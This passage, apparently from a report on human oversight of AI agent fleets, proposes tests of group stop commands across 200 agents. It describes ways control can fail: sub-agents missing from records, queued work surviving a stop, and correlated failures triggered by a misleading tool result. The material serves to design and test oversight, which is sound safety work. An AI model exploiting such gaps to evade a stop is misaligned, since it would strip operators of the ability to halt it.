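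Group control makes better use of people's time because one employee can pause 200 agents with one command, without understanding any particular case. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises older fan-out models for covering only one-to-one interaction, which excludes group commands. Shared limits can also cap the total damage from actions that software can count, such as payments and deletions. But if 200 recruitment agents each misjudge one applicant, no rate or spending limit will reveal it, and somebody still has to look at the applications. The fan-out calculation therefore still applies to individual decisions that need a person's judgement.

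### A test with 200 agents

Supervision should be the easiest part to test. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can use and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. Testers could do the same with refund agents, then plant errors and record how many the employee corrects in time. If the number of agents working effectively levelled off at five, but employees began to miss more errors at three, the company should plan for fewer than three agents per employee.

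To test control, the testers would run the same tasks with 1, 10 and 200 agents, all connected to copies of the real systems. They would issue a group stop while parent agents were starting sub-agents and the queues were full, then count every action that took effect afterwards. In other trials, two employees would give conflicting orders. To measure how correlated the agents' failures are, the testers would send all the agents the same misleading tool result and record how many failed.

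One successful stop of 200 agents is less informative than 200 separate successes. If ρ is the correlation between failures, *N* agents provide about as much information as *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 200 agents provide less information than ten independent ones. Testers should therefore count each group stop as one trial, and would again need 59 successes in a row to be confident of a success rate of at least 95%.

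If the group of 200 stopped as reliably as a single agent, and each order had the same effect whichever employee gave it, TS 8200 could apply unchanged, with the whole group treated as the system. If stops failed only because sub-agents were missing from the record or queued work remained after the stop, the standard would need requirements for registering agents and cancelling their work. Failures that began only above a certain number of agents would justify a limit on group size. If employees missed planted errors even with two or three agents each, a better stop function would not make up for it, and the company would have to run fewer agents or give them less to decide.
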